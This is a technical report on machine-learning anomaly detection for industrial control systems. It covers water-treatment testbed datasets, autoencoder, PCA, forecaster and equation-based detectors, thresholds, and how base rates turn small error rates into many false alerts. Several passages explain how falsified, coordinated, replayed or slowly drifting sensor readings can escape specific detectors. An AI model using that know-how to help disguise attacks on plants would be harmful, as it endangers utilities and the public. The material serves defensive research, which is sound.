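# Machine-learning anomaly detection in critical infrastructure: reliability, false alerts and their cost

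## Industrial control systems and how they are watched for attacks

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process, and the software that supervises them. Waterworks, power stations and factories depend on these systems. They are a type of operational technology (OT), which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. OT once ran in isolation, on proprietary protocols. Operators have since connected much of it to business networks and remote-access tools, which has given intruders a route to pumps and valves.

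Machine-learning anomaly detection is one defence against attacks on industrial control systems. A model learns from recorded data how a plant normally behaves, and a detector built on the model flags readings that depart from that pattern. The detector can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it also flags harmless departures, which somebody at the plant then has to look into. In their survey of the field, *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Umer and Jilani (2022) list the rate of false alarms among the problems that hold back deployment.

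### One tank and one false reading

The first stage of a water-treatment plant shows the parts of an ICS. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) runs a small working plant for security research, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). In its first stage, raw water enters a tank through a motorised valve (tag MV-101), a level sensor (LIT-101) measures the depth, and a pump (P-101) sends the water on to chemical dosing. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, switches the valve and the pump according to the level reading. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings and displays them to the operators, while a database called the historian stores them. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes one network between the field devices and the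 controllers, and another between the controllers and the SCADA workstation.

The controller acts on the sensor reading even when it is wrong, so anyone who can change the reading can manipulate the equipment. In one of their staged attacks, Goh and colleagues tried to overflow a tank by shutting off its outflow pump, P-101, and holding the reading from its level sensor, LIT-101, at 700 mm for 12 minutes. Because the reported level stayed constant, nothing signalled the controller to close the inlet. The water level took nearly two hours to settle afterwards.

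*The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack on a water tank. One of the tank's two feed pumps starts when the level drops below 4 metres, and the other when it drops below 1 metre. The attacker replaces the true level with a reading of 0.5 metres, so both pumps start and run for the 60 hours of the attack. The tank fills to its full level of 6.5 metres and overflows. The attacker also adds a changing offset to the level sent to the SCADA system, which hides the rise from the operators.

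In January 2024, real intruders made a water tower overflow without falsifying any readings. They broke into the control system of Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, through a remote-access portal. According to Practical Engineering, an engineering website, they changed a set-point on a booster pump, which then kept running after the tower was full.

### Limit alarms, signatures and anomaly detection

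Plants have always had some protection against overfilled tanks, such as limit alarms, which sound when a reading leaves a fixed range. At Muleshoe, a limit alarm on an accurate level sensor could have been enough if the intruders had left it alone. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners report in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that such groups have disabled alarms once they gained access to an operator's screen.

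A more basic weakness is that an attack can keep every reading within its permitted range. Taormina and colleagues give the example of large volumes of water leaving the tanks at night, when demand is low. The flow itself may be ordinary and suspicious only because of the hour. The ranges can also be too wide. Umer and Jilani describe a tank with a specified upper bound of 1,100 litres, which the engineers had also written into the control logic. In the plant's data, the volume never went above 900 litres. A limit alarm set from the specification would not go off at 1,000 litres, even though the plant does not reach that volume in normal operation.

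Signature rules compare activity in the plant with a list of known attack patterns and flag any match. Umer and Jilani credit them with few false positives, but the list cannot include new attacks. Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, consider signatures unsuitable for ICS because they believe most attackers of these systems are state-backed and use previously unknown flaws. That is probably too sweeping. The groups in the CISA advisory got into water, food and energy sites by trying default or weak passwords on exposed remote-access software, and in some cases they caused physical damage. Rules for known methods would help against such groups, but much less against an attacker who has studied one plant and designed an attack for it.

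Anomaly detection starts from a description of normal operation and flags whatever does not fit. Unlike a limit alarm, this description can cover relations between readings. In the tank example, if the flow meter shows water coming in and the pump is off, the level must rise, so a steady 700 mm is impossible even though 700 mm is an unremarkable depth. Engineers can write such relations by hand from the design of the plant. Kim and colleagues note that detectors built this way rarely raise false alarms, but that the control logic is enormous and vendors mostly refuse to hand it over. Machine-learning detectors avoid both difficulties by learning the relations from data. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input.

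### What the detector watches, and what it learns from

A detector can watch either the messages on the plant's network or the process data (time series of sensor readings and actuator states). Network traffic was the natural starting point because methods for it already existed in office computing. Umer and Jilani describe detectors that use packet headers, connection counts and the timing of messages. Many plants share the same industrial protocols, such as Modbus, so a vendor can sell one product to all of them. A model of one plant's process data, however, is of little use at another, because each plant has its own components, size and function.

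Neither network traffic nor process data reveals every attack. A correctly formed command to run a pump may look normal on the network and still flood a site. Process data would show the flood, but not an intruder who copies files without touching the equipment. This report focuses mainly on detectors that use process data, which shows the physical effects of an attack.

There are too few recorded attacks to train such a detector on examples of both normal operation and attacks, the way a spam filter is trained on both spam and legitimate mail. Umer and Jilani's table of ICS incidents worldwide from 2001 to 2019 has eighteen entries, one of which is a generator test. Many attempts also end before they reach the process. Fortune (2024) reported that attackers in Lockney, another Texas town, were stopped before they could access the water system, so the attempt would have left nothing in the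 process data to learn from. Goh and colleagues point out that even when a plant's records contain unusual periods, its owners can at best assume which of them were faults or attacks.

Designers therefore train models only on normal operation. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, still give the rarity of anomalies and the absence of labels as the reasons. This approach assumes that the training data contain no attacks and that they include all the normal behaviour that matters. The second assumption failed for Kim and colleagues. SWaT's backup pump, P-102, stayed off throughout the training period, so their model always predicted "off" for it and could not learn how it relates to the main pump. If a plant switched to its backup pump for maintenance, such a model would have no way to distinguish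 this unfamiliar but normal behaviour from an attack.

### Counting errors

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with labels that mark each reading as normal or under attack. The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 readings, with 12% from periods of attack, the share Lee and colleagues give for the SWaT test data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 900 (true positives) | 300 (false negatives) | 1,200 |
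| Normal | 88 (false positives) | 8,712 (true negatives) | 8,800 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attack readings that the detector flags: 900 / 1,200 = 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal readings that it flags: 88 / 8,800 = 1%. Some authors, Taormina and colleagues among them, report the complement, the true-negative rate, here 99%.
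- Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack: 900 / 988, or about 91%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.82. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

The invented detector is similar to real ones. Lee and colleagues' own model, which learns a graph of the relations between sensors, reached an F1 of 0.82 on SWaT, with 97% precision and 72% recall. Its F1 was 0.65 on WADI, a companion dataset from a water-distribution testbed.

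These figures all count readings, but operators receive alerts. SWaT logs one reading a second, so the 12-minute attack on the tank spans about 720 readings, which a sensible system would combine into one alert. False positives can be grouped in the same way. The 88 in the table could come from a single disturbance lasting a minute and a half, which would interrupt the operator once, or from 88 separate seconds spread over the record, which could interrupt the operator 88 times. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases.

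Ranking detectors by counts of individual readings can put them in the wrong order. Yun (2021), from the South Korean institute that publishes the HAI test data, compared two methods on a short record with three separate anomalies. The first method correctly flagged six seconds and wrongly flagged three. The second correctly flagged ten seconds and made no mistakes, so it had better precision and recall. Yun still judged the first method more effective because it was better at signalling the three anomalies as separate events.

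Kim and colleagues counted by event and reported that their detector found 29 of 36 attacks. Their models, one for each stage of the plant they covered, produced 67 false positives in total. Many of these overlapped in time, and merging the duplicates left 20. Counting by event also requires conventions. In three pairs of SWaT attacks, the second attack follows the first within 42 seconds and hits the same point, and the detector, which works on 100-second windows, could not tell the two attacks apart.

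### The public test data

Most published results come from a few public datasets. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) calls SWaT, WADI and HAI the de facto benchmarks. Researchers also often use BATADAL, which comes from the competition that Taormina and colleagues describe.

| Dataset | Process | Channels | Normal operation | Period with attacks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
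| SWaT | Water-treatment testbed, six stages | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 41 listed, 36 with physical effect |
| WADI | Water-distribution testbed, three stages | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 |
| HAI (version 22.04) | Boiler, turbine and water-treatment rigs, joined by a simulator | 86 | 279 hours | 100 hours | 58 |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network of a town | 43 | 365 days | About 6 months, plus a test set | 7 in each |

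The owners of the testbeds staged the attacks in SWaT, WADI and HAI, and the organisers of BATADAL simulated theirs, so none of these datasets includes an attack by an outsider. This lets the labels come from a log of when each attack began and ended, but it also limits the attacks to those a research team thought of and could carry out.

SWaT produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. The dataset has 51 channels, from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, and its original release also includes network traffic. Goh and colleagues counted 36 attacks, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to five attacks that had no physical effect and so cannot appear in process data. They considered three more impossible to detect. One targeted a valve that is missing from the data, one failed because the tank was already full, and in the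 third, mechanical interlocks kept the pumps from starting. Kim and colleagues put the length of the attacks at between 2 minutes and 9.5 hours.

WADI comes from the same university and covers the water's path after treatment, through elevated reservoirs to consumer tanks. Its channel count also varies by source, with 123 on SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page and 127 in Lee and colleagues' description. In 2019 SUTD issued a revised version that omits readings from some periods when the plant was unstable, so comparing two WADI scores requires checking which version each used.

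The Affiliated Institute of ETRI in South Korea created HAI. In *HAI 1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe coupling a turbine, a boiler and a water-treatment rig through a simulator, and running benign and malicious scenarios automatically over long periods. The simulator models steam-turbine and pumped-storage power generation and makes the three rigs depend on one another. The dataset has grown from 59 channels and 38 attacks in its 2020 release to the figures in the table, which come from the project's page, icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset*. The developers also made the attacks in the 2022 version much harder to detect.

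BATADAL's organisers generated its data by simulating C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. They released one reading per channel per hour, whereas SWaT and HAI provide one per second. Contestants received a year of data from normal operation and a second set with seven attacks, only one of them fully labelled, to imitate the situation investigators face after an incident. The test set contained seven different attacks. In some of them, the simulated attacker replayed readings from the same hour one or two days earlier so that the supervisory screen showed plausible values.

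Attacks also look different in each dataset. Kampourakis and colleagues measured the shape of the signals during attacks and typically found frozen readings in SWaT, repeating patterns in WADI, and sustained drift and oscillation in HAI. The labels do not record these differences because they only separate attack from normal. A detector that scores well on one dataset may therefore have been tested on only one style of attack.

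## How a detector turns sensor readings into an alert

Most detectors that use process data follow the same steps. A model estimates what the readings should be, and the detector subtracts this estimate from the measurements to get the residual. It then reduces the residual to one number, the anomaly score, and compares the score with a threshold. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) treats these steps separately because an attack can go unnoticed at any of them. The residual may not change at all, or it may change but the scoring or the threshold may hide the change.

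### The autoencoder pipeline

An autoencoder pipeline starts by scaling the readings. A tank level varies over hundreds of millimetres while a pump is either 0 or 1, so in raw units an error on the level would outweigh any error on the pump. To correct for this, pipelines usually subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) does this for SWaT's 51 channels, using means and standard deviations from the training data only, so that a later attack cannot shift the scale.

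The software then cuts the record into windows, which are short runs of consecutive readings from all channels. A window with 100 readings from each of 51 channels gives the network 5,100 numbers at once. Some autoencoders instead take the readings from one moment at a time, so they can check whether those readings are consistent with each other but not whether the readings change plausibly over time.

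The network has an encoder, which compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the window from the code. If the code were as long as the window, the network could copy its input and would learn nothing. With a shorter code, it has to use regularities in the data. For example, if the inflow and the valve state always change together, the code does not need to hold both. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, got their best results with a code half the size of the input.

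Training adjusts the network to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared difference between input and output over N windows of normal operation:

L = (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖²

Here xₙ is a window, x̂ₙ is its reconstruction, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The network gets better at reconstructing normal windows, but it isn't trained to reconstruct any others.

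Once the detector is running, the residual of a new window is r = x − x̂, and the score is the same squared error for that one window:

s = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ rᵢ²

Engineers set the threshold using a part of the normal record that they kept out of training. They score every window in it and pick a high percentile of those scores. Bommireddy and colleagues use the 99th, so about 1% of the held-out windows exceed the threshold. Engineers don't use the training data for this because a network usually reproduces it more closely than new data, which would make the threshold too low. The false-positive rate in service stays near 1% only if the plant keeps behaving as it did in the held-out record, which was not the case for most of the detectors that Shi and colleagues examined on SWaT.

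The detector flags every window whose score is above the threshold, but many designs wait for more evidence before sending an alert. Kravchik and Shabtai divide each channel's residual by the largest one seen in training, take the highest result across channels, and raise an alert only if that value stays above the threshold for a minimum time. This prevents alerts for momentary deviations but delays every true alert by at least that minimum time.

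### A worked example with two sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and normally match. The encoder stores their mean, z, and the decoder returns (z, z). The threshold is 0.02.

| Reading | Code z | Reconstruction | Residuals | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.1), normal | 1.05 | (1.05, 1.05) | −0.05, +0.05 | 0.005 | No |
| (1.0, 2.0), second sensor falsified | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | −0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
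| (2.0, 2.0), both falsified | 2.0 | (2.0, 2.0) | 0, 0 | 0 | No |

If the two readings differ by d, each residual has size d/2 and the score is d²/2. The threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the sensors. The ordinary mismatch of 0.1 scores well below the threshold, and the attack scores 25 times the threshold.

The attacker falsified only the second sensor, but the error is split equally between the two. The falsified reading raised the code, so the decoder also returned a wrong value for the unaltered sensor. The score correctly indicates that something is wrong, but an operator couldn't tell from the individual errors which sensor to suspect.

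In the last row, the attacker has moved both sensors by the same amount. The readings still match, so the reconstruction is perfect and the score is zero. This autoencoder checks only the relation between the sensors, so an attack that preserves the relation leaves no residual. Real autoencoders check many more relations, which makes such an attack harder to carry out, but an attack that preserved them all would still leave no residual.

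### Principal component analysis and Hotelling's T-squared

The two-sensor autoencoder is a small case of principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method. Process-control researchers had established PCA as a way to monitor plants by the early 1990s, according to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026). PCA finds the directions in which normal readings vary most and keeps only a few of them. For two sensors that normally match, the main direction is the line on which both readings are equal. The closest point on that line to any pair of readings is (z, z), the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the squared distance from the pair to the line is the autoencoder's score.

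PCA also offers a second measure, Hotelling's T², for how far a reading lies from the normal average along the directions that PCA has kept:

T² = Σₖ tₖ² / λₖ

In this formula, tₖ is the reading's position along direction k, measured from the normal average, and λₖ is the variance of that position in normal operation. Suppose the two sensors average 1.0, and their shared value has a standard deviation of 0.2. The reading (2.0, 2.0), in which both values are falsified, is then five standard deviations from the average, so T² is 25 although the reconstruction error is zero. T² can detect coordinated falsification that reconstruction error misses, but it will also rise when operators deliberately run the plant at a level not included in the training data.

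A neural autoencoder can represent nonlinear relations between channels, whereas PCA can represent only linear ones. Kravchik and Shabtai compared the two, applying PCA to short windows of readings as well as to single readings. On SWaT, the windowed PCA reached an F1 of 0.88, against 0.84 for the autoencoder. This surprised them, because they had expected their autoencoders to do clearly better. They thought the most likely reason was that many relations between SWaT's channels are linear. On WADI the autoencoder scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.68. On BATADAL, a more complex variational autoencoder did worse than the simple one.

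PCA was also far smaller and quicker to train. For 18-hour windows of BATADAL data, the PCA model took up 81 kilobytes and the autoencoder about 21 megabytes. Kravchik and Shabtai recommended trying PCA before any neural network, and that still seems sensible. Their F1 scores are probably somewhat too high, though, because they first removed channels whose readings were distributed differently in the training and test data. An operator installing a detector has no future data to compare, so Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing the two halves of the training record instead.

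### Forecasters and sensor graphs

A forecaster predicts the plant's current state from earlier states instead of reconstructing it. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common design, in which the model predicts the next state from the previous h states and flags an anomaly if the total difference between the predicted and observed states exceeds a threshold. The model may be a recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next, or a convolutional network, which slides short filters along the record. Forecasters are suited to detecting errors of sequence, such as when a pump starts but no flow follows.

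Forecasters can miss attacks because the recent past is usually a good guide to the next second, even during an attack. If an attacker raises a level reading gradually, the raised values become part of the forecaster's input and its predictions rise with them. When Kravchik and Shabtai modelled each channel separately, the models mainly caught abrupt changes. Forecasting further ahead revealed more attacks but also produced more false positives. *One class predictive autoencoder towards unsupervised anomaly detection on industrial time series* (2022) similarly criticises forecasters for concentrating on short-term dependencies and not learning the patterns common to the whole record.

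Modelling related channels together helps a detector catch falsified readings, because the attacker then has to keep several of them consistent. Kravchik and Shabtai tested this on a SWaT attack that makes a tank run low by reporting too high a level. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and searched for falsified readings that would escape it. When the detector modelled only the level sensor, they found readings that escaped detection and still emptied the tank. When it modelled one more channel, the readings that escaped detection no longer emptied the tank. They used recorded data, so the result still needs a test on a running plant.

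*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) presents the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a model that learns which sensors behave similarly. It represents each sensor by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts these during training so that sensors with similar behaviour have similar embeddings. A sensor's neighbours are the k other sensors with the most similar embeddings. The model forecasts each sensor's next value from its own recent readings and those of its neighbours, weighting some neighbours more heavily than others. It is trained to minimise the mean squared error of these forecasts.

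To compute its score, GDN takes each sensor's absolute error, subtracts that sensor's median error, and divides by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the errors). The score is the largest result across all sensors. Deng and Hooi chose the maximum because an attack may affect only one or a few sensors. They also smooth the score with a moving average because the model often predicts sudden but normal changes poorly, which causes sharp spikes in the error.

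### State-space models and GeCo

A state-space model uses explicit equations to predict the next state of a process from its present state and the control inputs. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, report that a group of experts from Singapore's water utility spent months on such a model of SWaT without success. Their own detector, GeCo, derives the equations from recorded data. For each channel, it tries combinations of up to three channels as inputs, in a sum and in a product, fits each candidate by least squares, and keeps the one with the smallest mean squared error. For SWaT's first tank, with a limit of two inputs, it found:

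level now = 1.0 × level one second ago + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can check this against the tank's behavior. The level stays constant when no water flows, and inflow and outflow have nearly equal and opposite effects. The drawback is that the search is slow. On a system with 128 processor threads, it took 15 hours for SWaT and almost 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many channels. Live detection takes about a millisecond or less per reading.

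GeCo adds up residuals over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each channel has a running total C:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |xₜ − x̂ₜ| − δ)

The allowance δ is the channel's mean residual in training plus one standard deviation, so ordinary residuals tend to lower the total C and larger ones raise it. GeCo raises an alert when C exceeds the channel's threshold, which is the highest total seen in training multiplied by a scale factor S. A cap on C keeps the alert from lasting long after the residuals have returned to normal.

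Adding up residuals lets the detector catch attacks that cause only a small error each second, such as the one that held the first tank's level reading at 700 mm. Suppose the inflow meter reads 2 and the outflow pump is off. The equation predicts a rise of 0.393 mm each second, but the reported level does not move. The residual of 0.393 mm is small for a tank of this size. With an invented allowance of 0.1 and threshold of 3, the total grows by 0.293 each second and crosses the threshold after 11 seconds.

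This calculation can miss a slow attack. If an attacker moved the reported level away from the true level by only 0.05 mm a second, the residual would stay below the allowance and the total would remain at zero, even though the reading would be wrong by 180 mm after an hour. Only the equation for another channel that depends on the level could reveal the attack.

GeCo detected 86% of the attacks in SWaT with four false alerts, and 79% of those in WADI with none. Wolsing and colleagues did not count an alert as false if it came within a minute of an attack. They also chose the scale factor and the cap separately for each dataset, which may have improved the results. With default settings, GeCo detected all five attacks in data from a simulated chemical process, with no false alerts.

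### Changes that a detector cannot register

An attack can raise a detector's score only if it changes the quantity the detector measures, and the gap in GeCo's level equation is a mild case of this limitation. Blakely tested a change-point detector, which scores how quickly each channel is changing, on data from a working sodium test loop with artificial disturbances added. One disturbance shifted channels by a constant amount, which changes the difference between consecutive readings only when the shift begins and ends. The detector did no better than chance on this disturbance.

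Another disturbance froze sensors at a fixed value. Blakely measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a disturbed reading scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The change-point detector reached only about 0.44. A healthy sensor always has some noise, so the frozen one varied less than normal and scored lower. Detectors that compare levels did much better, with an AUC of 1.00 for PCA reconstruction, 0.99 for Hotelling's T² and 0.97 for the autoencoder. But the change-point detector separated four other disturbances perfectly, so Blakely recommends combining detectors that measure different things.

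Replayed readings are harder to detect because each was once a genuine normal reading. Kravchik and Shabtai detected the replays in BATADAL through related channels that the attacker had not replaced. In Blakely's tests, the best detector of every family flagged almost none of the replayed readings, either on the test loop or on a simulated chemical process. Both processes ran at a steady state, so readings from an earlier hour probably looked much like current ones.

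Bommireddy and colleagues propose looking at timing instead. Their autoencoder converts each window into frequencies and reconstructs the phase and strength of each one. The phase records when a channel rises and falls relative to the others, so they argue that a replay or a slightly delayed command would disturb it even if the values looked realistic. This is plausible, but their F1 of 0.91 on SWaT is an overall score that doesn't measure replay detection separately.

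Frequency analysis works less well for short attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai note that it reveals slow changes that are easy to miss from one reading to the next, but a brief spike spreads thinly over all the frequencies. They needed windows at least as long as the plant's main cycle, and on SWaT several short attacks in a row merged into one long detection. WADI was unsuitable for this method because its few clear cycles last 24 hours, while its attacks last about ten minutes.

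### Window length, norm and threshold

The same model can miss more attacks or produce more false positives depending on three settings. One is the length of the window. A longer window contains more context, which helps with slow attacks and errors of sequence, but it dilutes short ones: in a window of 100 readings, a five-second spike affects only 5% of the entries. A long window also still contains attack readings for a while after the attack has ended, so the detector may go on flagging moments that the labels call normal. Kravchik and Shabtai measured the F1 of their windowed PCA at different lengths:

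| Readings per window | SWaT (one every 5 seconds) | WADI (one every 10 seconds) | BATADAL (one every hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Seven readings cover about half a minute in SWaT and seven hours in BATADAL, which may be why the longer windows helped on SWaT and hurt on BATADAL. The decline on BATADAL also depended on the model, since the autoencoder's F1 there stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 for windows of one to seven readings. Windows can also change how often a detector produces a score. Blakely's LSTM forecaster produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored each reading, so it would raise fewer false alerts at the same false-positive rate.

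Another setting is the norm, the rule that combines the residuals of all channels into one score. If 51 channels each have an ordinary error of 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.51. If an attack causes an error of 0.7 on one channel and the others happen to have no error, the sum of squares is 0.49, so the attack scores lower than the noise. The maximum, which GDN uses, easily separates the two cases, scoring the attack at 0.7 and the noise at 0.1. An attack that causes an error of 0.2 on every channel is easier to detect with the sum of squares, which rises to 2.04, than with the maximum, which rises to 0.2 and might pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

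The maximum also depends heavily on how the designers scale each channel's error. A sensor that hardly ever moves can have a tiny interquartile range, and dividing by it turns a trivial error into a high score. Shi and colleagues use a norm based on the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each residual normally varies and which residuals normally vary together:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

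Here μ is the mean of the normal residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. An error in a normally stable pattern then counts for more than an equal error in one that always fluctuates.

The threshold percentile is the most direct way to trade false positives against missed attacks. If the normal gap in the two-sensor example follows a bell curve around zero and 0.02 is the 99th percentile of the scores, moving to the 99.9th percentile raises the threshold to about 0.033. False positives fall from 1% of normal readings to 0.1%, and the smallest gap that the detector flags grows from 0.20 to 0.26. The loss of sensitivity can be much greater with real data, because real errors include the spikes that Deng and Hooi describe, and a threshold set above those spikes can hide much larger attacks.

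High percentiles are also hard to estimate. Bommireddy and colleagues set their threshold using 1,387 held-out windows, of which about 14 lie above the 99th percentile and only one or two above the 99.9th. Deng and Hooi set GDN's threshold at the highest score in the held-out data, so one unusual moment in that data can determine it. Bommireddy and colleagues cite 99% precision and 68% recall for GDN on SWaT. These results are consistent with such a strict threshold, because GDN produced few false positives but missed almost a third of the attack readings.

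Like a higher percentile, a higher scale factor S in GeCo raises every threshold. Wolsing and colleagues suggest starting with S at about 1.5. Performance on BATADAL declined when S was below about 1 or above about 4, while performance on HAI improved with higher values.

Kravchik and Shabtai instead set a maximum number of false alerts on held-out normal data, then searched for the lowest combination of threshold and minimum duration that stayed within it. A long minimum duration allows a lower threshold, which makes weak but persistent attacks easier to detect. Brief, strong attacks are easier to detect with a short minimum duration, which requires a higher threshold.

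## How many false alerts an error rate produces, and what they cost

The number of false positives a detector produces is its false-positive rate multiplied by the number of decisions it makes. A detector that scores one window every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, or about 1.05 million a year. If it flags 0.1% of normal windows, it produces about 3 false positives a day and 1,051 a year. If it flags 1%, which is the share a 99th-percentile threshold is meant to flag, it produces about 29 a day.

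The interval between decisions matters as much as the rate:

| One decision every | Decisions a day | False positives a day at 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Hour | 24 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

For a detector that scores each reading, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 86 false positives a day on SWaT's one-second data and about one every six weeks on BATADAL's hourly data. Operators therefore need to know the interval between readings before they can use a published rate.

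Counts of false alerts are easier to convert to a daily rate. GeCo raised four on SWaT, where the period with attacks lasts four days, so it averaged about one a day. Kim and colleagues' 20 merged false positives on the same dataset come to about five a day. GeCo raised no false alerts on WADI, but the period with attacks there lasts only two days, which is too short to rule out an average of one a day. A detector with that average, raising false alerts at random times, would raise none in two days about 14% of the time.

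### The base-rate argument

Whether an operator can believe an alert depends on how often attacks happen. Let π be the share of decisions that fall within an attack, d the recall and f the false-positive rate. Correct flags then make up a share πd of all decisions, and false positives make up (1 − π)f. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The hypothetical detector in the first section had 91% precision because 12% of its readings came from attacks. If an operator installed it in a plant that was under attack 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, its precision would fall to 0.7%, even with the same 75% recall and 1% false-positive rate.

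Dividing the share of flags that are real by the share that are false separates the plant from the detector:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × d / f

The designer can change d / f but not the term with π, which depends on how often the plant is under attack. Recall cannot exceed 1, so once it is fairly high, almost all further improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate.

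If there is one attack a year and the 30-second detector has a 0.9 probability of flagging it once, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces an average of 0.9 correct flags and 1,051 false ones a year. Roughly one flag in 1,170 is real. Perfect recall would improve this only to one in 1,052, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would improve it to one in 118. For half the flags to be real, the detector could make no more than about one false positive per million decisions.

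This calculation counts the attack once, but a 12-minute attack covers 24 windows. If the detector flagged 90% of them, about one flag in 50 would be real. The operator would still have 1,051 false positives to deal with.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. In his medical example, a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives.

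For intrusion detection, Axelsson imagined a small office installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches all of these records and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alerts are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of them, that share drops only to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, even if the detector misses nothing. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than the 1 in 100,000 he considered necessary.

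Axelsson admitted that his attack frequencies were subjective, and nobody can give a precise figure for a particular plant. This uncertainty hardly weakens the argument for plants, because most would expect far fewer than two attacks a day. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large security operations centre, where analysts review alerts from an organisation's computers and networks. Only about 0.01% of the daily alerts there were linked to real attacks. That share may not apply to process data, but it shows the same imbalance in practice.

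Because attacks are rare, the absence of an alert also looks more reassuring than it should. In the example with one attack a year, only about one unflagged window in 10 million is part of the attack. But if the detector never flagged anything, the figure would still be about one in a million.

### Runs of false positives and plants with many detectors

False positives often come in runs because a disturbance in the process can last longer than one window. If the 1,051 false positives a year arrive in runs of ten and the system combines each run into one alert, the operator gets about 105 false alerts a year, or two a week. With one attack a year and a detection probability of 0.9, one alert in 118 is real, which is ten times the proportion without grouping.

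Adding detectors increases the number of false alerts. A plant with 20 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, gets about 58 false positives a day. If these come in runs of ten and each run raises one alert, the plant gets about 6 false alerts a day, or 2,100 a year. If there is one attack a year and it shows up in only one detector, about one alert in 2,340 is real.

That total assumes that the detectors raise false alerts at different times. A single disturbance can trigger them in several detectors at once, so a plant that merges overlapping alerts, as Kim and colleagues did, would receive fewer than 2,100 a year.

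The alert budget should therefore be set for the whole plant and then divided among the detectors. If operators accept one false alert a week, each of the 20 detectors can raise one every 20 weeks. A detector makes 403,200 decisions in that time, so if each false alert is a run of ten false positives, its false-positive rate has to be about 0.0025%. This is 40 times stricter than the 0.1% budget in Blakely's plant study, which describes that budget as a rate that a control room could staff.

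Physical security has the same problem. UFGS, a set of guide specifications for US military construction, has a default limit of one false alarm every 30 days for each zone of an intrusion alarm system. A site with 100 zones could meet the limit and still get more than three false alarms a day. The limit covers only alarms caused by the equipment's own noise, so alarms set off by wildlife would add to that total.

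### How many alerts an operator can handle

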